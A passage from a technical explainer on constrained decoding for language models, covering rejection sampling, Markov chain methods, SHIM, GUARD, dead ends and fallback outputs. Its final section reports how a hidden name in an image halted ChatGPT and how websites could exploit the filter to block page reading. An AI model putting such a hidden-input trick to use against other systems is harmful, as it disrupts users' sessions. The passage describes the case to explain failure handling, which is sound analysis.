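The weights raised accuracy on the first three tasks, where the token check sometimes allowed beginnings that could no longer lead to a permitted output. They made no difference on text patterns or on a fifth task, molecule design, both of which had a perfect check. Much of the gain therefore probably came from dropping candidates that were bound to fail, not from better odds among permitted outputs. For JSON this is almost certain, because the score measured only whether the document was valid.

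### Revising one output

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* starts with one permitted output and repeatedly considers replacing it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* applies this to language models as follows:

1. Generate an output $y$ with a mask.
2. Propose another permitted output $y'$ by keeping some beginning of $y$ and generating the rest with the mask.
3. Replace $y$ with $y'$ with a probability that depends on how likely each output is under the model and how likely the software was to propose it. Otherwise, keep $y$.
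4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the current output.

If the software keeps nothing and generates each proposal from scratch, the probability in step 3 becomes

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\prod_t \alpha_t(y')}{\prod_t \alpha_t(y)}\right\},$$

where $\alpha_t(y)$ is the permitted mass at step $t$ of output $y$. The acceptance rate $G$ cancels out, so the software never has to know it. In the two-letter example, the product is 0.01 for *aa* and 0.99 for *ba*. The software therefore always accepts a change from *aa* to *ba*, but accepts the reverse change only 1% of the time. The probability of returning *aa* falls as follows:

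| Rounds | Probability of *aa* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 8.6% |
| no limit | 8.3% |

The software can return a permitted output after any number of rounds, but Parys and colleagues object that it has no principled rule for when to stop.

The paper used the benchmarks from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* to compare three ways of proposing changes. Starting from scratch worked best, reducing the KL divergence to about a fifth of its value for masking after ten rounds. Keeping a beginning of random length and cutting the text more often where the model was uncertain each reduced it to about half.

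The ranking was different for fuzzing. Input files from the method that cut at uncertain points covered the most code, reaching 33.7% of the branches in SQLite compared with 28.3% for masked files. The method that started from scratch came closest to the restricted target but covered less code than the other two proposal methods, though the differences between the three were small. Fuzzing aims to reach new parts of a program, and the model's own odds are only a rough guide to which inputs will do that.

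Parys and colleagues compared most of these methods on 1,034 database questions, using the same model and grammar.

| Method | Model outputs per question | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Plain rejection | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| Adaptive rejection sampling | 1.39 | 57.4% |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Markov chain, 10 rounds | 10 | 56.9% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 candidates | 10 | 56.7% |

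The five methods that correct the odds scored too close together to rank, since their results varied by more than a percentage point between trials, but the mask was clearly worse. The score measured whether a query returned the right data, unlike in the JSON test above, so this is good evidence that restoring the odds can improve accuracy. Sophisticated methods can also waste computation. Plain rejection needed only about two draws per question, whereas the last two methods always generated ten outputs.

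### Learning a correction for a grammar

All the methods so far repeat their extra work for each new prompt. Özgü and colleagues try to do it once per grammar with SHIM, a small program that predicts whether the finished output will be valid. They draw 1,000 unrestricted outputs from the model and run each through the grammar's parser. For every token, they record the token, the states of the parser and lexer, and whether the finished output was valid. They then train a simple statistical model to predict validity from the rest of the record. Training takes at most five minutes.

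During generation, the software adds the logarithm of SHIM's prediction to the logit of each permitted token. In the five-digit grammar from the section on changed odds, a first digit of 0 has a future validity of 1/16, so the ideal correction subtracts 2.77 from its logit. This finite penalty changes the odds among the permitted tokens, while the mask keeps the probability of forbidden tokens at zero.

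The lexer state helps when a word spans several tokens. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, the grammar has operators called *bvand*, *bvlshr* and *bvor*. After the model has written *bv*, the parser's state hasn't changed, because the operator is incomplete. But the lexer has already narrowed the possibilities to these three, and the next token will show which one the model is writing.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They measured the KL divergence from the restricted target to each method's distribution, so lower values are better.

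| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

SHIM's divergence was four to five times lower than the mask's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long to run. The simpler version was even faster than the mask, probably because it avoided openings that the grammar forces into long endings. The comparison with ASAp is less informative, because ASAp can need thousands of samples to converge. On one full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample, so running it for longer was impractical.

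SHIM was less reliable on database queries. The simpler version reduced the divergence on three of four test queries but raised it from 0.251 to 0.375 on the fourth. That was the only query that combined two tables, and the right choice depended on which table a column belonged to. SHIM applies the same correction to all texts with the same recent parser and lexer states, even if the model would continue them very differently. The correction is therefore approximate, and drawing more outputs does not remove the error.

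In a small test of speed alone, the Markov chain method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output. CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output and rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts. These figures favour SHIM for single requests, but they don't measure how much faster CARS becomes over many draws from one prompt. CARS also returns exact odds.

SHIM also needs enough valid outputs to learn from. If the model follows the rule in only 1 of every 1,000 draws on average, there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 training outputs contain no valid example. SHIM could then learn nothing about which choices lead to permitted outputs. Yet a mask often distorts the odds most when the model rarely follows the rule.

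### Retraining the model

No general method can train a language model to match the restricted target exactly, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* for models that write one token at a time and need only polynomial time per token, which means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. All standard language models meet this condition. The paper shows that for some model of this kind and some easily checked rule, no other model of this kind can match the restricted target.

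The proof uses puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Suppose a model writes a random puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, and the rule permits only correct solutions. A model that matched the restricted target would give every solvable puzzle a positive probability and every unsolvable one zero. Deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is hard, but anyone with such a model could do it quickly by reading off the puzzle's probability.

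The theorem concerns the worst case, so an exact model may still exist for a simple rule. The theorem is also consistent with CARS being exact, because CARS may need an enormous number of draws. Kim and colleagues also point out that training alone cannot enforce a ban, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

Their method, GUARD, therefore combines training with rejection. It trains a copy of the model to come close to the restricted target, then draws outputs from the copy until one passes the check. Let $A$ be the trained model's distribution, $G_A$ its acceptance rate, and $A^*$ the distribution of the outputs that pass. Then

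$$D(P^* \,\|\, A) = D(P^* \,\|\, A^*) - \ln G_A.$$

The first term on the right measures the remaining error in the odds, and the second grows with the number of rejections. Neither can be negative, so training that reduces the left-hand side lowers the upper limit on both.

Suppose that in the two-letter example, the trained model gives *aa* a probability of 0.1, *ba* 0.7 and the forbidden outputs 0.2. Its acceptance rate is 0.8, so the loop needs 1.25 draws on average instead of 9.3. But the loop returns *ba* only seven times as often as *aa*, and the correct ratio is eleven. The left-hand side is 0.232, with 0.009 from error in the odds and 0.223 from rejections.

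In one experiment, Gemma 2B had to write 30-token texts containing "amazing". Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, which cut the average number of draws per output from about 435 to 2.4. Training used 800,000 samples, so counting only draws, GUARD saves more than it uses after about 1,850 outputs. In a second experiment, GPT-2 had to write happy endings for stories with sad openings, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

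Kim and colleagues also tried asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt. This raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the texts became more alike and the word appeared nearer the beginning. With GUARD's trained model, the word's position stayed close to the restricted target. Describing a rule in the prompt can therefore greatly reduce the number of draws needed, but it may not preserve the odds under the original prompt.

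*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give better answers under a mask, without trying to preserve its original odds. In the paper's example, a model would describe something as "great" or "huge", but the grammar permits neither word. Under the mask, it picks "real", its top remaining choice, and ends up writing "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

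During training, the model writes several answers to each input under the mask, and an unmodified copy of the model gives each answer two scores without the mask. The first measures how likely the answer is given the input, which penalises answers that the model reached only because the mask had removed every option it rated as more likely. The second measures how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the answer, which penalises vague answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and needs no examples of correct answers.

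GrammarRL raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained model with the same mask, across translation into written sign language, text classification and the labelling of names. Training on only one of its two reward scores could make the model worse than before. GrammarRL keeps the ban and adds almost no computation to each answer, but it is designed to change the model's odds among the permitted outputs. It therefore suits developers who want one good answer rather than a representative sample.

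### Choosing a method

A developer can start by measuring how often the unrestricted model's outputs pass the check. Parys and colleagues found that CARS helps most when fewer than about half pass, so plain rejection sampling is usually good enough above that rate. At lower rates, CARS is a good fit for drawing many outputs from one prompt, and SHIM for many requests that share a grammar. GUARD makes sense only if the rule will stay the same for thousands of outputs.

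In the table, a draft is one complete output from the model, whether or not the software returns it.

| Method | Odds among permitted outputs | Cost of the first output | Cost over many outputs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | exact | $1/G$ drafts on average | the same for each output | finished texts |
| ASAp | exact in the limit | one masked output, with the mask's odds | may take thousands of outputs to converge | token probabilities and a mask |
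| CARS | exact | at most $1/G$ drafts on average | falls with each draw from the same prompt | token probabilities and a check on partial texts |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | approximate | 4.2 times a mask's model runs in the vowel test | about the same for each output | token probabilities and a check on partial texts |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with adaptive weighted rejection | exact in the limit | 5 to 10 candidates in the tests | the same for each output | token probabilities and a check on single tokens |
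| Markov chain Monte Carlo | exact in the limit | about 10 masked outputs in the tests | the same for each output | token probabilities and a mask |
| SHIM | approximate | 1,000 training drafts, then one output | up to 1.25 times a mask's running time | logits, a mask and, for best results, the parser's state |
| GUARD | approximate | at least 800,000 training drafts in the tests | 2 to 3 drafts each | model weights and a check on finished texts |
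| GrammarRL | deliberately changed | a training run, then one masked output | the same as a mask | model weights, a mask and sample inputs |

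## When every option is ruled out

The samplers described so far work only if the vetoes leave at least one permitted output and a way to reach it. Otherwise, the software has nothing to draw from. This can happen because the rules contradict each other, generation reaches a dead end, or the text never finishes.

### Contradictions, dead ends and endless outputs

Contradictory rules permit no output. For example, a JSON layout might require a whole number that is at least 10 and at most 5. The acceptance rate $G$ is then zero, and the formula for the restricted target gives 0/0 for every output. Rejection sampling never stops unless it has a limit, in which case it reports failure. That failure doesn't prove that the rules contradict each other, because permitted outputs may just be rare.

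Software has to analyse the rule itself to tell whether it is impossible or just rarely satisfied. This is easy when the rule is a finite automaton, because the software only has to search for a path from the starting state to an accepting state, where the text is complete and valid. If the output has to satisfy two context-free grammars at once, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a valid output exists.

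A dead end is a text that can't be continued into any permitted output, even though permitted outputs exist. An exact mask never leads to a dead end, because whenever a text can still be completed, the mask permits the next token of that completion. Dead ends therefore come from approximate checkers, sampling cut-offs, or combining several masks.

Two masks can cause a dead end even if each is exact for its own rule. In the two-letter example, suppose one rule requires the output to end in *a* and another requires both letters to be the same. Only *aa* satisfies both rules, but both masks permit *b* as the first letter, because *ba* satisfies the first rule and *bb* satisfies the second. After *b*, the first mask permits only *a* and the second only *b*, so no letter is left. The model reaches this dead end 10% of the time, which is how often it starts with *b*. A single mask for the combined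 rule would have removed *b* at the first step.

A model can always have a permitted next token and still never finish its output. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give the example of a model that keeps writing opening curly braces. Each brace is legal in JSON because the model could still close it later, but the text is invalid if the model reaches its length limit first. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that when a grammar is used as the mask, every output that ends with the end marker is valid. The proof doesn't cover outputs cut off by the length limit.

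Raising the limit doesn't always help. Suppose a masked model has one open brace, and at each step it opens another with probability 0.6 or closes one with probability 0.4. Let $x$ be the probability that it ever closes a given brace. It either closes the brace immediately or opens another and then has two to close, so $x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2$. The roots are $2/3$ and $1$, and $x = 2/3$ because the model opens braces more often than it closes them. A third of these outputs would never finish, even with no limit.

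### How separate vetoes empty the set

Developers often add rules one at a time, and each may seem mild. If each of $m$ independent rules allows half of the options, a fraction $2^{-m}$ remains. The table compares choosing from 20 tokens, a common top-k setting, with choosing from a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Vetoes | Share that passes them all | Average left of 20 | Chance that none of 20 is left | Average left of 100,000 | Chance that none of 100,000 is left |
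|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 0.0001% | 50,000 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 7% | 12,500 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.6 | 53% | 3,125 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 98% | 98 | practically 0 |
| 17 | 0.0008% | 0.0002 | 99.98% | 0.8 | 47% |

Five such vetoes empty the short list more than half of the time but almost never empty the full vocabulary. There are $10^{100}$ possible outputs of 20 tokens, so it would take about 332 independent vetoes to bring the average number left below one.

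Real vetoes are rarely independent. Vetoes that ban mostly the same options leave far more options than the table suggests, and two that conflict can leave none. For example, the software library EasyDeL can block the end marker until the text reaches a minimum length. The JSON record `{"a": [1]}` from the section on grammars is complete after six tokens, and the grammar then permits only the end marker. If the minimum length is ten tokens, the two rules together permit nothing. Each rule works on its own, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

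### Truncation before the mask

Top-k sampling can cause a dead end if the software applies it before the mask. In the five-token example from the first section, suppose a rule permits only *your* and *that*. With k = 2, top-k keeps the two most probable tokens, *all* and *the*, and the mask then removes both. If the software applies the mask first, *your* and *that* remain, and top-k keeps them.

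A cut-off that runs last can't empty the set if it always keeps at least one of the tokens it receives, as EasyDeL's top-k filter does by default. Applying the mask first also doesn't make top-k discard valid outputs it would have kept without a mask, because removing forbidden tokens can only move a permitted token up the ranking. *ChopChop* (2025) proves a general version of this for its own decoding procedure, with both top-k and top-p sampling. If the checker never rejects a text that could still be completed, any valid output the model could produce without the constraint remains possible with it and is at least as probable as before.

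Masking first is slower, because the software has to check many more tokens against the grammar. *Grammar Resampling* (martindevans, 2025) explains how the program llama.cpp avoids most of this work. The program draws a token without the grammar and checks only that token. If the grammar forbids it, the program runs the whole procedure again with the grammar applied first. Without any cut-offs, this gives exactly the masked distribution. A permitted token with probability $p$ comes up on the first draw with probability $p$ and on the second with probability $(1-\alpha)p/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted mass. The sum is $p/\alpha$.

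### A number that GPT-2 could not finish

Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, measured how often truncation before the mask leads to a dead end. They prompted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for a real number that was at least 0 and less than 1. The output had to be a zero, a decimal point and any number of digits. The software could use only the point, the ten single-digit tokens and the end marker. At each step, it kept the model's 200 most probable tokens and then applied the mask.

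After "0.", the model could draw any digit. If it drew 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the end marker was the only permitted token among the 200 candidates for the next token, so the output ended there. If it drew 0, 6, 7, 8 or 9, which happened with probability 0.434, the 200 candidates included neither a digit nor the end marker, so no token was permitted and generation stopped. Although the format accepts infinitely many numbers, the only possible outputs were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with a total probability of 0.566.

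Tests that always chose the most probable token would have missed the fault, because the software then always wrote 0.5 and never reached a dead end.

The problem came from applying the top-200 cut-off before the mask, not from the grammar, which accepts "0.7" as a valid number. If the software had masked first, at most eleven tokens would have remained after a digit. The cut-off would have kept them all, so the output could always have ended.

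Cut-offs can also make outputs endless by removing the end marker. Iturbide and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation, using the model's recommended settings (a temperature of 0.7, a cut-off at the 20 most probable tokens, and a top-p of 0.8). The end marker's logit was usually so low that these settings removed it. Fewer than 100 different outputs remained possible.

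### Going back one token

Iturbide and colleagues repair dead ends with a procedure that remembers which tokens led to them:

1. Start with an empty text and an empty list of extra bans.
2. Compute the probabilities of the next tokens, using the original mask and any extra bans for the current text.
3. If at least one token remains, draw one. If it is the end marker, return the text. Otherwise, append it and go back to step 2.
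4. If no token remains, delete the last token of the text, ban that token after the text that preceded it, and go back to step 2.
5. If no token remains and the text is empty, report that the model can't produce any output.

Suppose GPT-2 writes "0.7". The software finds no permitted next token, deletes the 7, bans it after "0." and draws again. The list of bans persists between runs, so once the software has banned 0, 6, 7, 8 and 9 after "0.", it never reaches a dead end again.

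Sometimes the software has to go back more than once, because a new ban can turn an earlier text into a dead end. Iturbide and colleagues show that repeating the repair eventually produces a set of bans that leaves no reachable dead end, unless no output is possible at all. In a second test with GPT-2, they kept the top 310 tokens, and the probability of a dead end fell toward zero with each new ban. Since the cut-off depends on the model's probabilities, a list of bans built for one prompt may ban the wrong tokens for another.

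The repair bans a token only when no output could be finished after it, so it doesn't change which outputs the software can finish. Numbers that the top-200 cut-off had already made impossible, such as 0.7, remain impossible.

The repair can change the odds between outputs because it gives the dead end's probability to nearby alternatives. In the soup example, suppose *microwave* leads to a dead end instead of being banned. Going back one word gives the same odds as the mask did, while restarting gives the odds of the restricted target. In the first GPT-2 test, the five outputs and all the dead ends branched off from the same text, so each output became 1.77 times as likely and their relative odds stayed the same.

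*AdapTrack* backtracks further to stay closer to the model's original probabilities. In its example, a model has started a function name with *matrix_*, and the mask then removes the model's most likely continuation. Another likely name, *linalg.matrix_rank*, is valid but begins differently. The method uses a form of rejection sampling to decide whether to revise the start of the name, and here it reaches *linalg.matrix_rank*.

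Backtracking can also take a very long time. Suppose the mistake is at the third token, each position from the fourth to the twentieth offers two permitted tokens, and the dead ends appear only after the twentieth. The software may have to visit $2^{17}$, or 131,072, dead ends before it returns to the third token. *Prompting Is Programming* (2022) objected to backtracking after a failed check because the number of possible continuations grows rapidly and running a large model takes a lot of computation.

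### Checking that an ending still fits

Avoiding a dead end is better than backing out of it. For rules that a finite automaton can express, Dang and colleagues mask every token that would make it impossible to finish the text within the length limit. They wrote that, as far as they knew, existing systems such as Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's service did not guarantee that the text could finish within the limit. Asadulaev's later engine, described in the section on grammars, does guarantee this.

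The software works backwards from the limit. Let $n$ be the limit, and let $\delta(s, v)$ be the state that the automaton reaches from state $s$ after token $v$. Define $\beta_t(s)$ as 1 if a text in state $s$ after $t$ tokens can still finish in time, and 0 if it can't. Then

$$\beta_n(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \beta_{t-1}(s) = \max_v \beta_t(\delta(s,v)).$$

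The second formula means that a text can finish if at least one next token leads to a state from which it can finish. The software pads shorter outputs to length $n$, so a finished text stays finished. At step $t$, the mask permits token $v$ only if $\beta_t(\delta(s,v)) = 1$.

For example, suppose the output consists only of curly braces, nested at most four deep, with a limit of six tokens.

| Tokens left | Numbers of open braces from which the text can finish |
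|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

After three opening braces, three tokens are left. A fourth would leave two tokens to close four braces, so the software masks the opening brace and the model has to start closing the ones it has opened. If $\beta_0$ is 0 for the starting state, no permitted output fits within the limit, so the software can detect the contradiction before generation begins.

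Dang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 requests that the model had to turn into function calls of at most 128 tokens. They combined each mask with sequential Monte Carlo, using 4 or 16 candidates. The last row of the table adds a statistical model, described below.

| Method | Valid JSON, 4 and 16 candidates | Valid Python-like calls, 4 and 16 candidates | Time per token compared with no mask |
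|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 95.3%, 95.4% | 98.1%, 99.2% | 1.08 times |
| Mask with length limit | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 1.10 times |
| Mask with length limit and statistical model | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3.1 to 10.2 times |

Quadrupling the number of candidates barely helped the ordinary mask with JSON, while checking the limit removed every failure and added almost no time. But a valid output can still be wrong, because near the limit the mask forces the model to close whatever is open. An address might end halfway through the street name, and the program reading the record would get no warning because the record would still parse. Developers should set a generous limit and flag outputs that come close to it.

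Like any mask, this one doesn't account for how likely each ending is. The extension estimates that likelihood with a *hidden Markov model*, a simple statistical model in which each token depends only on a hidden state, and each hidden state depends only on the one before. Software can therefore merge all continuations from the same hidden state and add up their probabilities exactly, which gives an estimate of how likely the language model is to finish with a valid output.

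Dang and colleagues train the hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, using two million outputs sampled from it. On one modern graphics processor, sampling takes about two hours and training up to three. During generation, the software combines the two models' next-token probabilities in a weighted geometric mean. The hidden Markov model gives zero probability to any token that can't lead to a valid ending in time, so the token's combined probability is also zero.

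The extension raised accuracy only when the software ran several candidates. The table gives the share of correct answers to 500 questions that the model had to turn into database queries.

| Candidates | Ordinary mask | Mask with length limit | With statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

With one candidate, nothing corrects the errors in the statistical model's estimates. The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 16 candidates, accuracy on JSON function calls rose from 69.7% to at most 71.6%. The strongest reason to use the method is therefore its guarantee that the output will finish, which holds without the slower extension.

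The method applies only to finite automata, and Dang and Ermon acknowledge the same restriction in their work on diffusion models. Automata can approximate some grammars by limiting how deeply structures nest, but the resulting automata are large. The one for the database language had about 8,000 states in a form that can follow several paths at once and 57,000 in the ordinary form.

### What to do when nothing is left

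Software has to check that at least one token is still allowed before it samples. If every logit is minus infinity, the usual softmax calculation subtracts infinity from infinity and produces an invalid number, which may crash the program. Masking with a large negative number, such as minus one billion, instead of minus infinity can cause a worse fault. If the mask sets every logit to that number, softmax gives all the tokens the same probability, and the software picks a forbidden token at random.

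After detecting an empty set, the software can fall back on one of the following.

| Fallback | When it helps | What happens to the vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | always | all hold |
| Backtrack | at dead ends, and with endless outputs if the length limit counts as a rule | all hold |
| Return a reserved output | always | all hold for other outputs, and the developer must check the reserved one |
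| Relax a rule | if that rule caused the problem | the relaxed rule no longer holds |
| Use finite penalties from the start | always produces some output | none is guaranteed |

Returning an error is the simplest choice when another program reads the output and can handle failure. The software must also withhold the unfinished text, since a partial record or answer may violate the rule. If the rules contradict each other, backtracking eventually ends in an error too, so it needs a limit on the number of attempts.

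A reserved output is a fixed text that every rule permits, such as "I can't answer that." If the model gives this text a positive probability, the acceptance rate is above zero and the restricted target is always defined. Sampling may still be slow because the text may be extremely improbable, so the software should return it directly. The text must also be in a format the recipient can use. For example, a program that parses JSON needs a valid record with a field for failure, not an English sentence.

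Errors and reserved outputs can reveal information. If an assistant refuses a question only when the true answer is secret, the refusal confirms that there is a secret. To avoid this, the developer has to make the assistant also refuse some questions that have no secret answer.

Before relaxing a rule, the developer should remove top-k and top-p cut-offs, which aren't vetoes. Removing the cut-off would have solved the GPT-2 problem without permitting anything the format forbids. If every token is still ruled out, the developer can relax a style rule before a safety rule. The Antislop sampler already relaxes its style ban when redrawing produces the same word again. The software should report which rule it relaxed so that no one using the output relies on that rule.

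If every available token has a finite penalty, the rules relax automatically and the least penalised tokens gain most of the probability. For example, if breaking the format has a penalty of 5 and revealing a secret has a penalty of 20, the difference multiplies the odds of breaking the format rather than revealing the secret by about 3.3 million. This may be the right compromise, but nothing alerts the developer that a rule has failed. If all the tokens have the same penalty, softmax cancels it and the model behaves as if there were no penalty.

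### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when writing certain names. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the text before it reached the user. The same names worked normally in OpenAI's service for developers, so the filter applied only to the chat application.

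OpenAI did not explain most of the names. The filter may have begun with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. OpenAI lifted the block on another name, David Mayer, and told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

For some questions, the ban left few useful answers. A screenshot from the Berkman Klein Center (2024) shows the error in response to "Who is Jonathan Zittrain?", a question about the centre's director. But in many other cases, the software could have given a permitted answer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer. The software could have sorted the list without that name and explained the omission.

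Ending the whole chat also gave outsiders a way to interrupt it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image of a mathematics problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica warned that a website could use a banned name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. ChatGPT could have enforced the same ban with less disruption by replacing the single reply with a reserved message and letting the chat continue.
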